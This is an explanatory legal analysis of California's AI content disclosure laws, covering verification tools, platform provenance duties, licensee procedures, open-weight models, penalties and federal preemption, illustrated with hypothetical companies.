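A general AI detector uses patterns in a file's content to estimate whether any AI system made it. It does not need a mark, but it can wrongly flag genuine work and miss the output of unfamiliar systems. A disclosure verification tool checks for marks from a particular provider. If Fernhill's tool finds none, the picture could be a photograph, another company's AI image or a Fernhill image that has lost its marks.

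Suppose people submit 100 pictures to Fernhill's tool. Fernhill's system made 20, other AI systems made 30, and the remaining 50 are photographs. The tool finds the mark in 15 of Fernhill's pictures and raises no false alarms. Someone who read "nothing found" as "authentic" would be wrong about 35 of the 85 pictures with a negative result, or 41%. Only five of those are the tool's mistakes, because the other 30 came from systems whose pictures it isn't meant to detect.

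A verifier can often support the conclusion that a file is AI-generated, but it can support the opposite conclusion only in special cases, such as when a trusted record from a camera matches the file. Senator Becker blurred this distinction when he told KQED that anyone would be able to put a file into a verifier, such as one from C2PA, and determine "whether or not it is AI-generated".

### OpenAI's tool in late 2026

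OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced an image-only preview of its public verification tool on 19 May. On 31 July, two days before the Act took effect, the company added audio support and an API. It had also started to add Google's SynthID watermark to its images, which already had C2PA records. The table shows what OpenAI's marks and checks covered by late 2026, according to its help page.

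| Content | Marks that OpenAI adds | Who can check for them |
|---|---|---|
| Images | C2PA record and SynthID watermark | Anyone |
| Audio | SynthID watermark | Anyone |
| PDF files | C2PA record | Anyone |
| Text | Watermark for ChatGPT users in the European Union; optional for API customers | Approved research and academic institutions |

The help page lists no marks for video because OpenAI has discontinued Sora, its video generator. The restriction on text checks does not violate California's Act, which requires a tool only for images, video and audio.

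OpenAI warns on its help page that a file with a negative result may come from an unsupported product, predate the marks or have lost them in later handling. An audio clip may also be too short, and OpenAI recommends clips of 10 to 60 seconds.

A positive result means that an OpenAI tool probably processed the file, but the result alone does not show whether the tool generated the content or edited something a person had made. A surviving C2PA record can show which, though OpenAI says a watermark alone does not.

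OpenAI's audio may not comply with SB 1000. The help page lists only a watermark for audio and does not mention a linked record with the time, identifier and other details that the law requires. If there is no such record, OpenAI would have to show that providing one was not technically feasible, which would be difficult because C2PA's format also works for audio.

OpenAI's page for the tool describes uploading a file or using the API, but not entering a web address. If "or" is read more strictly, to mean that a tool must accept both uploaded files and web addresses, the tool would be missing a required feature.

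OpenAI designed its tool to find marks associated with OpenAI, although Google uses the same watermarking technology, SynthID. The tool could therefore return a negative result for a picture from Google's generator that contains a SynthID watermark. OpenAI said in May that it wanted to support checks across the industry.

### Using someone else's tool

SB 1000 lets a provider direct people to a third party's tool instead of building one. The tool must meet all the Act's requirements, work with the provider's disclosures and be "clearly and conspicuously accessible" through the user interface of the provider's AI system. A link on a rarely opened help page would probably not be enough.

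This option matters most to the small developers that SB 1000 brought under the Act. It could also help the public if many providers chose the same tool, because one check would cover all of them. Under the 2024 text, a person with a suspicious picture might have had to try each company's tool separately.

A provider could direct people to a public C2PA verifier, which is the obvious choice, but this satisfies the Act only if the verifier complies, and the provider bears the risk that it does not. A verifier that displays every name in a record would break the rule on personal information, and one without an API or similar technology would lack another required feature. A verifier would also be incompatible with Fernhill's disclosure if Fernhill relied on a watermark that the verifier could not read.

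A developer who publishes a model without a user interface has nowhere to put the link, so she may have to offer her own tool.

### Limits on access

The 2024 text let a provider limit access to its tool only because of "demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of its GenAI system". SB 1000 also allows limits to prevent people from misusing the tool for malicious purposes.

The addition makes sense because a public detector can help people defeat a watermark. An attacker can make a small change to Dana's picture, submit it to Fernhill's tool, and repeat this until the tool no longer finds the mark. A forger can also adjust a genuine photograph until the tool reports a watermark. The old exception fit these attacks poorly because they threaten the watermark, not the AI system that made the picture.

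An hourly limit on checks would slow both attacks while leaving the tool open to ordinary users. Limits must be "reasonable", and the tool must remain publicly accessible, so Fernhill could not restrict image checks to approved institutions the way OpenAI restricts text checks.

Saving money is not a permitted reason for limiting access. OpenAI offers free API checks up to a limit and lets public-interest users, such as newsrooms and fact-checkers, apply for a higher one. Commercial fraud prevention doesn't qualify for the higher limit. This exclusion is easy to defend if the ordinary limit is meant to stop abuse, but harder if it is meant to contain costs.

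### Limits on data, and TechNet's objection

The files people check can be sensitive. A reporter might submit a leaked photograph, or a victim of abuse might submit a fake nude image of herself. SB 1000 bars a provider from collecting, using, keeping, selling or sharing personal information from the tool's users, or from the content they submit, "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply". The provider may keep contact details to communicate with people who opt in.

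These restrictions are broader than the old ones, as Morrison Foerster says, in that they cover use, sale and sharing as well as collection and retention. But SB 1000 deletes a separate rule in the 2024 text that barred providers from keeping any submitted content longer than necessary, and the new restrictions protect only personal information. Fernhill could therefore argue that it may keep a submitted picture of an empty beach and train its next model on it. The old rule would have made that much harder to defend. The committees did not mention this deletion in their analyses. OpenAI goes further than the new text requires by promising not to train on submitted files and to store them only if the law requires it.

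TechNet objected in June that the bill restricted "limited operational data needed to maintain and improve disclosure tools" and relied too heavily on user feedback. The objection had some merit, because people who receive a wrong negative result usually don't know it is wrong and so can't report it. If Fernhill's tool kept missing watermarks after a popular app compressed the pictures, the failed files would help engineers find the cause.

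However, Fernhill could run its own pictures through the same app and learn much the same thing. It could also count file types and detection scores without linking them to anyone. These alternatives make TechNet's case fairly weak, and the August amendments kept the restriction.

The restriction conflicts with the new power to prevent misuse. To limit each person's checks, Fernhill has to recognize repeat visitors, usually by an IP address or an account, and both can be personal information. Fernhill may impose limits but does not have to, so collecting an address for this purpose is not obviously "necessary to comply". An earlier draft made an exception for data "reasonably necessary for user authentication", according to an April analysis from the California Legislature, but the final text does not. A court would probably tolerate a short-lived record of IP addresses, since the power to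 limit access would otherwise be nearly useless, but a compulsory account with a name and phone number would be much harder to justify.

### What platforms must do from January 2027

AB 853 created the platform duties in 2025, and AB 2713 rewrote them before they could take effect. The duties apply to social media, search and other services with more than two million monthly users. A messaging service counts if it lets someone send content to more than 100 people at once. A 2025 analysis from the California Legislature describes an earlier draft of AB 853 that also covered web browsers and advertising networks, which lawmakers later removed.

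Suppose Dana posts her edited picture on a large social network in February 2027, with Brightwater's C2PA record still attached. Under the final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, the network must

1. detect that the picture has provenance data;
2. show users whether that data or a digital signature identifies the picture as AI-made, substantially altered by AI or captured by a camera, and name the system or camera;
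3. let users inspect the system provenance data.

The final version of AB 2713 only requires a platform to report what the provenance data or signature indicates, so the platform does not have to determine for itself whether content is AI-made. An intermediate draft would have required an interface that "reliably indicates whether content was generated" by AI, which could have meant analyzing files that had no marks. Under the final version, a false record could lead a platform to display a false notice without violating this rule.

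The platform could also have trouble applying the words "substantially altered". It has to flag only substantial alterations, but Brightwater's record may be marked just "altered", even if someone only removed a speck of dust. The platform must then either flag a trivial edit or risk missing a serious one.

Users can inspect the data on the platform, through a link to another site, or by downloading it. AB 853 would have let a platform meet this duty by offering a copy of the picture or video with its data attached, but copyright owners feared that this would encourage piracy. According to an April 2026 analysis from the California Legislature, Assemblymember Wicks responded by limiting the download to the data alone. The data must be in a format that people cannot easily attach to unrelated content, which should make it harder to move a real record onto a fake picture.

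### The ban on stripping data

To the extent technically feasible, a platform also may not "knowingly strip any system provenance data or digital signature" from content. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) applied this ban to content that people upload or the platform distributes. AB 2713 added content that people download, so a platform cannot display Dana's record on its own pages and then remove it from the copy her friend saves.

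A platform will have a weak defense if it argues that it did not "knowingly" strip metadata because its compression software automatically drops it from every file. The platform must first detect the data, so once its software has found Brightwater's record, it can hardly claim not to have known about it. The early draft of AB 853 banned stripping without requiring knowledge.

Even if the network keeps Brightwater's record, compressing the picture means the hash in the record no longer matches, and a C2PA validator will report a problem. The network could avoid this by checking the original file first and then adding a signed record of its own compression, but the Act does not require it to add that record. A platform that leaves a broken record attached has arguably not stripped anything, even though anyone who downloads the picture will get a validator warning.

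### Tests of platforms in 2025

Platforms had already promised to do some of this voluntarily. In February 2024, Meta committed to labeling images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads when it could detect "industry standard indicators" that AI had made them.

In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with Sora, a well-known generator that used Content Credentials, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. Seven failures out of eight is a poor result for such a file, though a test of one video cannot establish how often each platform fails.

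Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger test in 2025. It published 516 AI-made posts across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled only about 30% of them. This is better evidence of a general problem, though the test measured whether platforms labeled the posts, not whether the files kept their provenance data. A post may lack a label because the generator added no mark, the platform deleted the mark, or the platform read the mark but didn't display a label.

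Both tests predate the legal duty, so they provide a baseline rather than a measure of compliance. They also suggest what enforcers should check. YouTube's notice might not satisfy the new rules if viewers had to open the description to find it, because the information must be "clearly and conspicuously available". A useful test in 2027 would be to upload files with known, valid records, look for the notice, and then download each file to check whether the record is still there.

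### When only a watermark survives

SB 1000 was supposed to close the gap Becker described, in which a provider could embed a mark that no platform had to read. It mostly does so for new files, because a provider that follows the standards test will usually attach a C2PA record. But a screenshot of a picture loses that record, so only a watermark can remain.

Platforms can ignore data that fails AB 2713's standards test. The table shows how this affects different files.

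| What remains when someone posts the picture | Can the provider's tool identify it? | Must the platform show it? |
|---|---|---|
| A valid C2PA record | Yes | Yes |
| A C2PA record that no longer matches the picture | Usually, with a warning | Probably, but it must avoid presenting the record as reliable |
| A watermark that leads to a stored C2PA record | Yes | Unclear |
| A watermark in a private format, with no standard record | Yes | No |
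| Nothing | No | No |

The third case is the difficult one. A city attorney could argue that the platform must find and show the stored record, because it follows the standard and is arguably "otherwise associated with" the picture. The platform would answer that it can reach the record only by reading a private watermark, which the Act lets it ignore. The city attorney's argument is much stronger if the provider supports C2PA's common lookup method and gives platforms access to its detector.

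Other software must be able to use providers' tools, so a platform could check each unmarked upload by sending it to the tools of Fernhill, Brightwater, OpenAI and every other provider. However, the Act does not require this, and a large platform would quickly exceed ordinary usage limits. It would also send its users' pictures to many other companies. A shared detector that the platform could run on its own servers would be more practical, but attackers would have more chances to obtain and study it.

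The gap therefore remains for many screenshots, and possibly for whole classes of content. If OpenAI's audio has only a SynthID watermark, as its help page indicates, a platform may not be required to read anything in the file, even when someone uploads the original. The ban on stripping would not protect that watermark either, because it covers only system provenance data and digital signatures. The separate ban on deleting watermarks that Newsom announced alongside SB 1000 might protect it.

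### Cameras from 2028

Platforms must also show when data identifies content as coming from a camera, but few cameras and phones will supply that data before the manufacturers' duty begins in 2028. Even then, new devices must embed a disclosure by default, but only to the extent that doing so is technically feasible and complies with widely adopted standards.

The early draft of AB 853 included three protections for device users that the final text drops: a notice about the settings at first use, an indicator whenever the device was adding provenance data, and a way to opt out. The final text still requires manufacturers to offer users "the option to include" a disclosure, which implies that users can decline, but it does not require manufacturers to tell them they can.

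## Who is responsible when a model is licensed, modified or downloaded

Fernhill built its image generator and runs it on its own servers, so it is clearly responsible for the disclosure in Dana's picture. Responsibility is harder to assign when a developer publishes a model, a hobbyist alters it and an app company offers the altered version to the public. The Act places most of the duties on covered providers, but it also has rules for licensees and websites that host models.

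### Who "produces" a system

A covered provider is a person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million users to reach "those who download and modify open-source systems", according to a California Senate committee analysis.

Few of those people have a million users, so under the old text someone could have downloaded a popular image model, switched off its marking software and offered it on a website with 50,000 monthly visitors without having to provide any disclosure. The million-user threshold was also hard to apply to downloaded models, because a developer can't easily count people who run copies on their own computers. According to another analysis from the California Legislature, the Senate's appropriations committee thought widening the definition might bring more cases to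 court, but it could not estimate the cost.

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an open image model, training it further on a small set of pictures so that every image it generates looks like a woodcut. If she offers the model to the public, she is probably a covered provider, because the phrase "otherwise produces" is broad and the Senate committee had people like her in mind. She could argue that she modified a system that somebody else produced. The Act's wording gives that argument some support, because the licensing rules use the word "modified" and the definition of a covered provider does not. If she keeps the model on her own computer and posts only the pictures, the system isn't publicly accessible and she doesn't have to provide a disclosure.

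Some hobbyists publish only an adapter, a small file that changes another model's style. Because an adapter can't make a picture by itself, it is hard to describe as a system that "can generate" content. The person who combines it with a model and puts the combination online is more likely to be a covered provider.

Suppose Larkspur sells a greeting-card app that sends each customer's request to Fernhill's model and displays the picture that comes back. Larkspur could argue that it is not a covered provider because it wrote the buttons and menus, while Fernhill built the part that generates pictures. A city attorney could respond that customers use the app as a single system and that Larkspur coded it. Larkspur has the better argument if its app only passes requests along, because the Act's separate rules for licensees would have little purpose if every licensee were already a covered provider.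 Its argument weakens if it fine-tunes the model or combines several models.

This matters because Larkspur's software might compress Fernhill's pictures and drop their C2PA records. If Larkspur is not a covered provider, it does not have to add its own disclosure. It has arguably not "modified" Fernhill's system either, because the model still works as before and only its output has changed. This gap could be common, since many small apps in the 2025 audit of image generators did not pass on such marks.

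The definition also covers chatbots that write only text, and the Act requires every covered provider to offer a tool for checking images, video and audio. Read literally, this means a two-person chatbot company must offer the tool even though its system produces nothing for the tool to detect. A court is unlikely to require that, but SB 1000 removed the user threshold that used to exempt small companies.

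### Services sold only to businesses

In June, TechNet asked for "a clear exemption for business-to-business uses". In a letter that the California Legislature printed, it argued that providers would otherwise face liability for content made by customers they do not control. The final law contains no such exemption.

TechNet's argument is weaker for hidden disclosures than for rules about harmful content. Fernhill can add its name and the time to a file without knowing what the customer draws. TechNet's argument is stronger when the customer runs the model on its own servers and can switch off the marking software, but the licensing rules deal with that situation.

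Even without an exemption, some business services fall outside the Act because they are not "publicly accessible". An image generator that a car manufacturer built for its own designers is clearly one of them. A service that any business can join with a credit card is probably public, since businesses are part of the public. The difficult case is a model sold only through negotiated contracts to customers who put it in public apps. Californians can then use the system, and the definition does not require them to get access from its maker. Washington's law avoids the problem by covering only systems open to consumers for personal use.

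### The exemption for video games

The 2024 text exempted products limited to video games, television, streaming, movies or "interactive experiences", as long as users did not generate the content. The final text of SB 1000, which CalMatters reproduces, exempts only "exclusively non-user-generated videogames".

The March draft of SB 1000 would have limited the exemption to video games that could not produce highly realistic images. Becker dropped that change after talks with the industry, and the Assembly committee reported in June that the bill "no longer changes the scope of this exemption". But the committee's analysis also included a letter from CITED praising the bill for removing the undefined term "interactive experiences". Whether or not the June text narrowed the exemption, the final wording does, as Morrison Foerster confirms.

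The change makes little difference to ordinary films and television. A studio that makes its special effects with a private AI system isn't a covered provider, because the public cannot use the system. The change matters more for a streaming service that lets viewers generate a new ending, or for a museum exhibit that generates portraits of visitors.

A game that uses AI to draw scenery as the player explores is exempt. If players can also design a character by typing a description, the studio could argue that "non-user-generated" describes the game its staff made, not the pictures players generate in it. A public lawyer would point to the word "exclusively" in the exemption. The lawyer's reading fits the law's purpose better, because players could save those pictures and post them anywhere.

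### The licensee procedure

Suppose Fernhill licenses its model to Larkspur, which runs it on its own servers and later switches off the disclosures. The dates below assume that Fernhill takes the full time allowed.

| Time | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2026, when the license begins | Fernhill notifies Larkspur of its obligations under the Act |
| Monday 11 January 2027, 9 a.m. | Fernhill discovers that Larkspur has switched off the disclosures |
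| Thursday 14 January, 9 a.m. (72 hours) | Fernhill must have terminated Larkspur's authorization or sent a warning |
| Monday 18 January, 9 a.m. (96 hours after a warning) | Larkspur must have fixed the system or stopped using it, and told Fernhill which |
| Afterwards, with no deadline | If Larkspur sent no report, or reported doing neither, Fernhill reports it to the Attorney General |

The old rule was harsher. It required a contract term on disclosures and also required Fernhill to revoke the license within 96 hours. Fernhill could not let Larkspur fix the system first. The March draft would have shortened that period to 48 hours, and the June draft set it at 72.

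The final version gives an honest licensee a chance to correct a mistake, such as an update that breaks the marking software. It also places a duty directly on the licensee, which partly addresses another TechNet complaint, that the bill left model developers to police their customers. But it gives a licensee acting in bad faith more time too. Larkspur could produce unmarked pictures for seven days after Fernhill discovered the problem, and even then the Act would not require Fernhill to end the license.

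The Act also leaves a gap if Fernhill terminates the license without sending Larkspur a warning. Larkspur's statutory duty to fix the system or stop using it begins only when it receives a warning, so the Act would not order Larkspur to stop, and Fernhill would have no duty to report it. Fernhill could still sue Larkspur for using its software without permission, but the state might never learn about the unmarked pictures.

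The first notice is also less useful than it sounds. It must describe "the licensee's obligations", but the Act never states directly that a licensee must keep the disclosures working. A licensee has that duty if it is a covered provider itself or has received a warning. A careful provider would therefore keep the old contract term, even though SB 1000 no longer requires it.

### What a provider has to know

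Fernhill must act only if it "knows" that an "identifiable" licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies. SB 1000 adds that a provider has no duty to "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire".

A newspaper report that names Larkspur and shows unmarked pictures from its app might give Fernhill the necessary knowledge, but an anonymous email probably would not. Fernhill could also learn of a problem from users of its checking tool, whose feedback the Act requires it to collect. A user might write, for example, that the tool never finds a mark in Larkspur's cards. Fernhill wouldn't have to investigate, so it could avoid the procedure by ignoring such messages, unless a court decided that it had deliberately avoided learning the truth.

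Under a duty to monitor, Fernhill might have to inspect its customers' servers or the pictures their users make, and a developer who gives a model away would need staff to track how thousands of strangers use it. A narrower rule could have avoided routine surveillance by requiring providers only to look into credible reports.

### Open-weight models

The procedure works least well for models with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable code can run the model without the developer's involvement.

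Marking is often done by a program separate from the model's weights, which runs after the model has produced a picture. Programs that sign C2PA records work this way, and so do watermarking systems such as SynthID. Someone with the weights can leave that program out and get the same picture without a mark. A developer could instead train the model to produce watermarked pictures, but anyone who controls the weights can train it further to weaken the watermark.

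Suppose Fernhill publishes its weights with the marking software and an open-source license. It can put the required notice of obligations in the license file. It will usually not know who has downloaded the model, and it does not have to do anything more about licensees it cannot identify. When it can identify a licensee, the option of sending a warning helps, because the old rule required Fernhill to revoke the license and many open-source licenses do not allow that. The Assembly committee described the redrafting as a way to fit "common licensing practices".

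Removing the user threshold therefore matters more for open models than the licensing procedure does. If the woodcut hobbyist offers an altered copy on a public website, she must mark the pictures it generates as far as technically feasible. If she doesn't, a city attorney can sue her directly, whether or not Fernhill has heard of her.

Neither rule does much about someone who downloads the model, leaves out the marking software and makes fake pictures at home. He hasn't made a system publicly accessible, and he has no duty as a licensee until Fernhill identifies him and sends a warning. This is also one of the easiest ways for someone who wants to deceive others to get an unmarked picture.

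### Websites that host models

From 1 January 2027, under AB 853 as published by the California Legislature, a hosting site "shall not knowingly make available" a generative AI system that does not place disclosures under Section 22757.3. A hosting site is any website or app from which Californians can download a system's source code or weights, including free ones. The definition has no minimum size, so it could include a hobbyist's personal website as well as a large collection such as Hugging Face.

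SB 1000 did not amend this section, but it rewrote Section 22757.3, which this section refers to. The old Section 22757.3 covered the visible label first, then the latent disclosure, then the licensing rules. SB 1000 removed the visible label from it, so the latent disclosure now comes first. The reference still works because it names the whole section. A reference to only the old subdivision on latent disclosures would now point to the licensing rules.

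AB 853 places the duty on a "GenAI system hosting platform" but defines "GenAI hosting platform". The definition also lacks the word "of" after "model weights". SB 1000 reprinted the definition without correcting either drafting mistake. A hosting site could argue that the Act regulates something it never defines, though a court would almost certainly treat the two terms as the same because the definition has no other use.

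The phrase "does not place disclosures" is harder to interpret. Read alone, it would ban downloads of text-only models, which never place disclosures. The words "pursuant to Section 22757.3" avoid this result if they refer only to disclosures that the section requires. That reading also protects assistive systems until 2029, but it makes the rule much broader than the legislators who wrote AB 853 would have expected in 2025, because the section now applies to models of every size.

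It is also unclear when a downloadable model "places" a disclosure. If Fernhill's download includes marking software that runs by default, the site can reasonably say that the system places disclosures, even though users can remove the software. If somebody uploads only the weights, nothing in the download can sign a record. The site might argue that weights alone are not a complete system, but the definition of a hosting platform expressly includes sites that offer weights.

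Most cases will probably depend on the word "knowingly". The Act does not require sites to test the models they host, and a site with a large collection could not easily run every one. But some uploads have an obvious problem, such as a copy of Fernhill's model whose description advertises "watermark removed". Once the site had read that description, it would have to take the copy down or at least stop offering it to Californians, though copies already downloaded would keep working.

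### Penalties and who may sue

Each violation carries a fixed penalty of $5,000, and a prevailing plaintiff also recovers reasonable attorney's fees and costs. Only the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel may sue for the penalty, so Dana cannot claim it if Fernhill leaves her picture unmarked. The law firm WilmerHale's blog post *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) found that only one of the session's AI and privacy bills, a bill on children's chatbots, gave injured people a new right to sue.

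Each day counts as a separate violation for covered providers, large online platforms and camera makers. If the hobbyist's public website produced unmarked pictures throughout October 2026, she would owe $155,000 for the 31 days. Unlike a licensee, she would have no right to a warning or to 96 hours to fix the problem.

The list does not include hosting sites or licensees. A site that knowingly offered one unmarked model for all of January could argue that it had committed a single $5,000 violation. A public lawyer might instead try to count each download as a violation. The same uncertainty affects providers, because the Act does not specify whether each unmarked file is a violation. If Fernhill released 10,000 unmarked pictures in one day, the penalty would be $5,000 if the court counted days and $50 million if it counted pictures. Counting days is the more natural reading, since the daily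 rule would add little if every picture were already a separate violation.

SB 1000 also deletes the separate remedy against licensees who keep using a system after the provider revokes their license. Government lawyers could have asked a court to order these licensees to stop and to pay attorney's fees. A licensee who ignores a warning now faces the ordinary penalty, which is a weak deterrent if the court imposes it only once.

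Falsely presenting a system as assistive technology carries a penalty of $50,000 a day. That penalty expires on 1 January 2029, but the ban on such claims does not. SB 1000 exempts violations of the ban from the ordinary $5,000 penalty, and that exemption has no end date. From 2029, a false claim in an advertisement will therefore still be illegal but will carry no penalty under the Act. A false entry in the disclosure itself would still violate the disclosure rules. The missing penalty looks like a drafting oversight, and the Legislature has two years to correct it.

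The clause on suits filed before 30 September would end a case against Fernhill for not offering a visible label but allow one over a missing provider name to continue. If someone sued over the missing label later, Fernhill could argue that lawmakers who ended pending cases are unlikely to have wanted new ones about the same conduct.

### Enforcement and legal challenges by December 2026

As of early December 2026, there were no widely reported suits under the Act or court challenges to it. In November, the Attorney General sued OpenAI in a separate matter over cybersecurity incidents, accusing the company of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

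The closest constitutional dispute concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data. The developer xAI argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that a federal judge refused to block the law but thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". He also examined the law more closely than courts traditionally have with disclosure rules for businesses. According to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the case went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, and a free-speech organization filed a brief there in July defending the public's need for transparency.

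A decision for xAI would make a challenge to the disclosure rules more likely, but California would have a stronger case than it does against xAI. Courts are usually most lenient when a law requires a company to state plain facts about its own product, and a system's name and the time of creation are plainer facts than a description of training data. Dropping the visible label also helps California, because hidden data doesn't change how an artist's picture looks. A challenger's best argument is probably that the state is putting a message inside other people's art and satire. The Assembly committee noted in June that court proceedings had blocked two of California's 2024 laws on election deepfakes, but those laws restricted what people could distribute or required platforms to remove content.

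The federal government has threatened state AI laws more broadly. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a single national standard. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so it tells federal agencies to act. The Justice Department set up a task force on 9 January 2026 to sue states. The Commerce Department missed its 11 March deadline to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April. The list was still unpublished in June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group.

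In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, Jenner & Block expected the administration to target the most comprehensive laws in Colorado and California, but left open whether that list would also include rules on watermarks and provenance data. Another part of the order is more directly relevant. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it calls for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal AI transparency standard that would override state ones. Whether the commission has the legal power to adopt such a standard is a separate question.

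Congress could override the Act more securely, and both chambers worked on drafts in 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a House draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". California could reply that its Act regulates the files a system produces, not how developers build models, although that distinction would mean little to a developer who builds a watermark into the weights. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. The Senate draft's effect on the Act would depend on how the final wording defined those laws and whether it exempted rules about labeling content.
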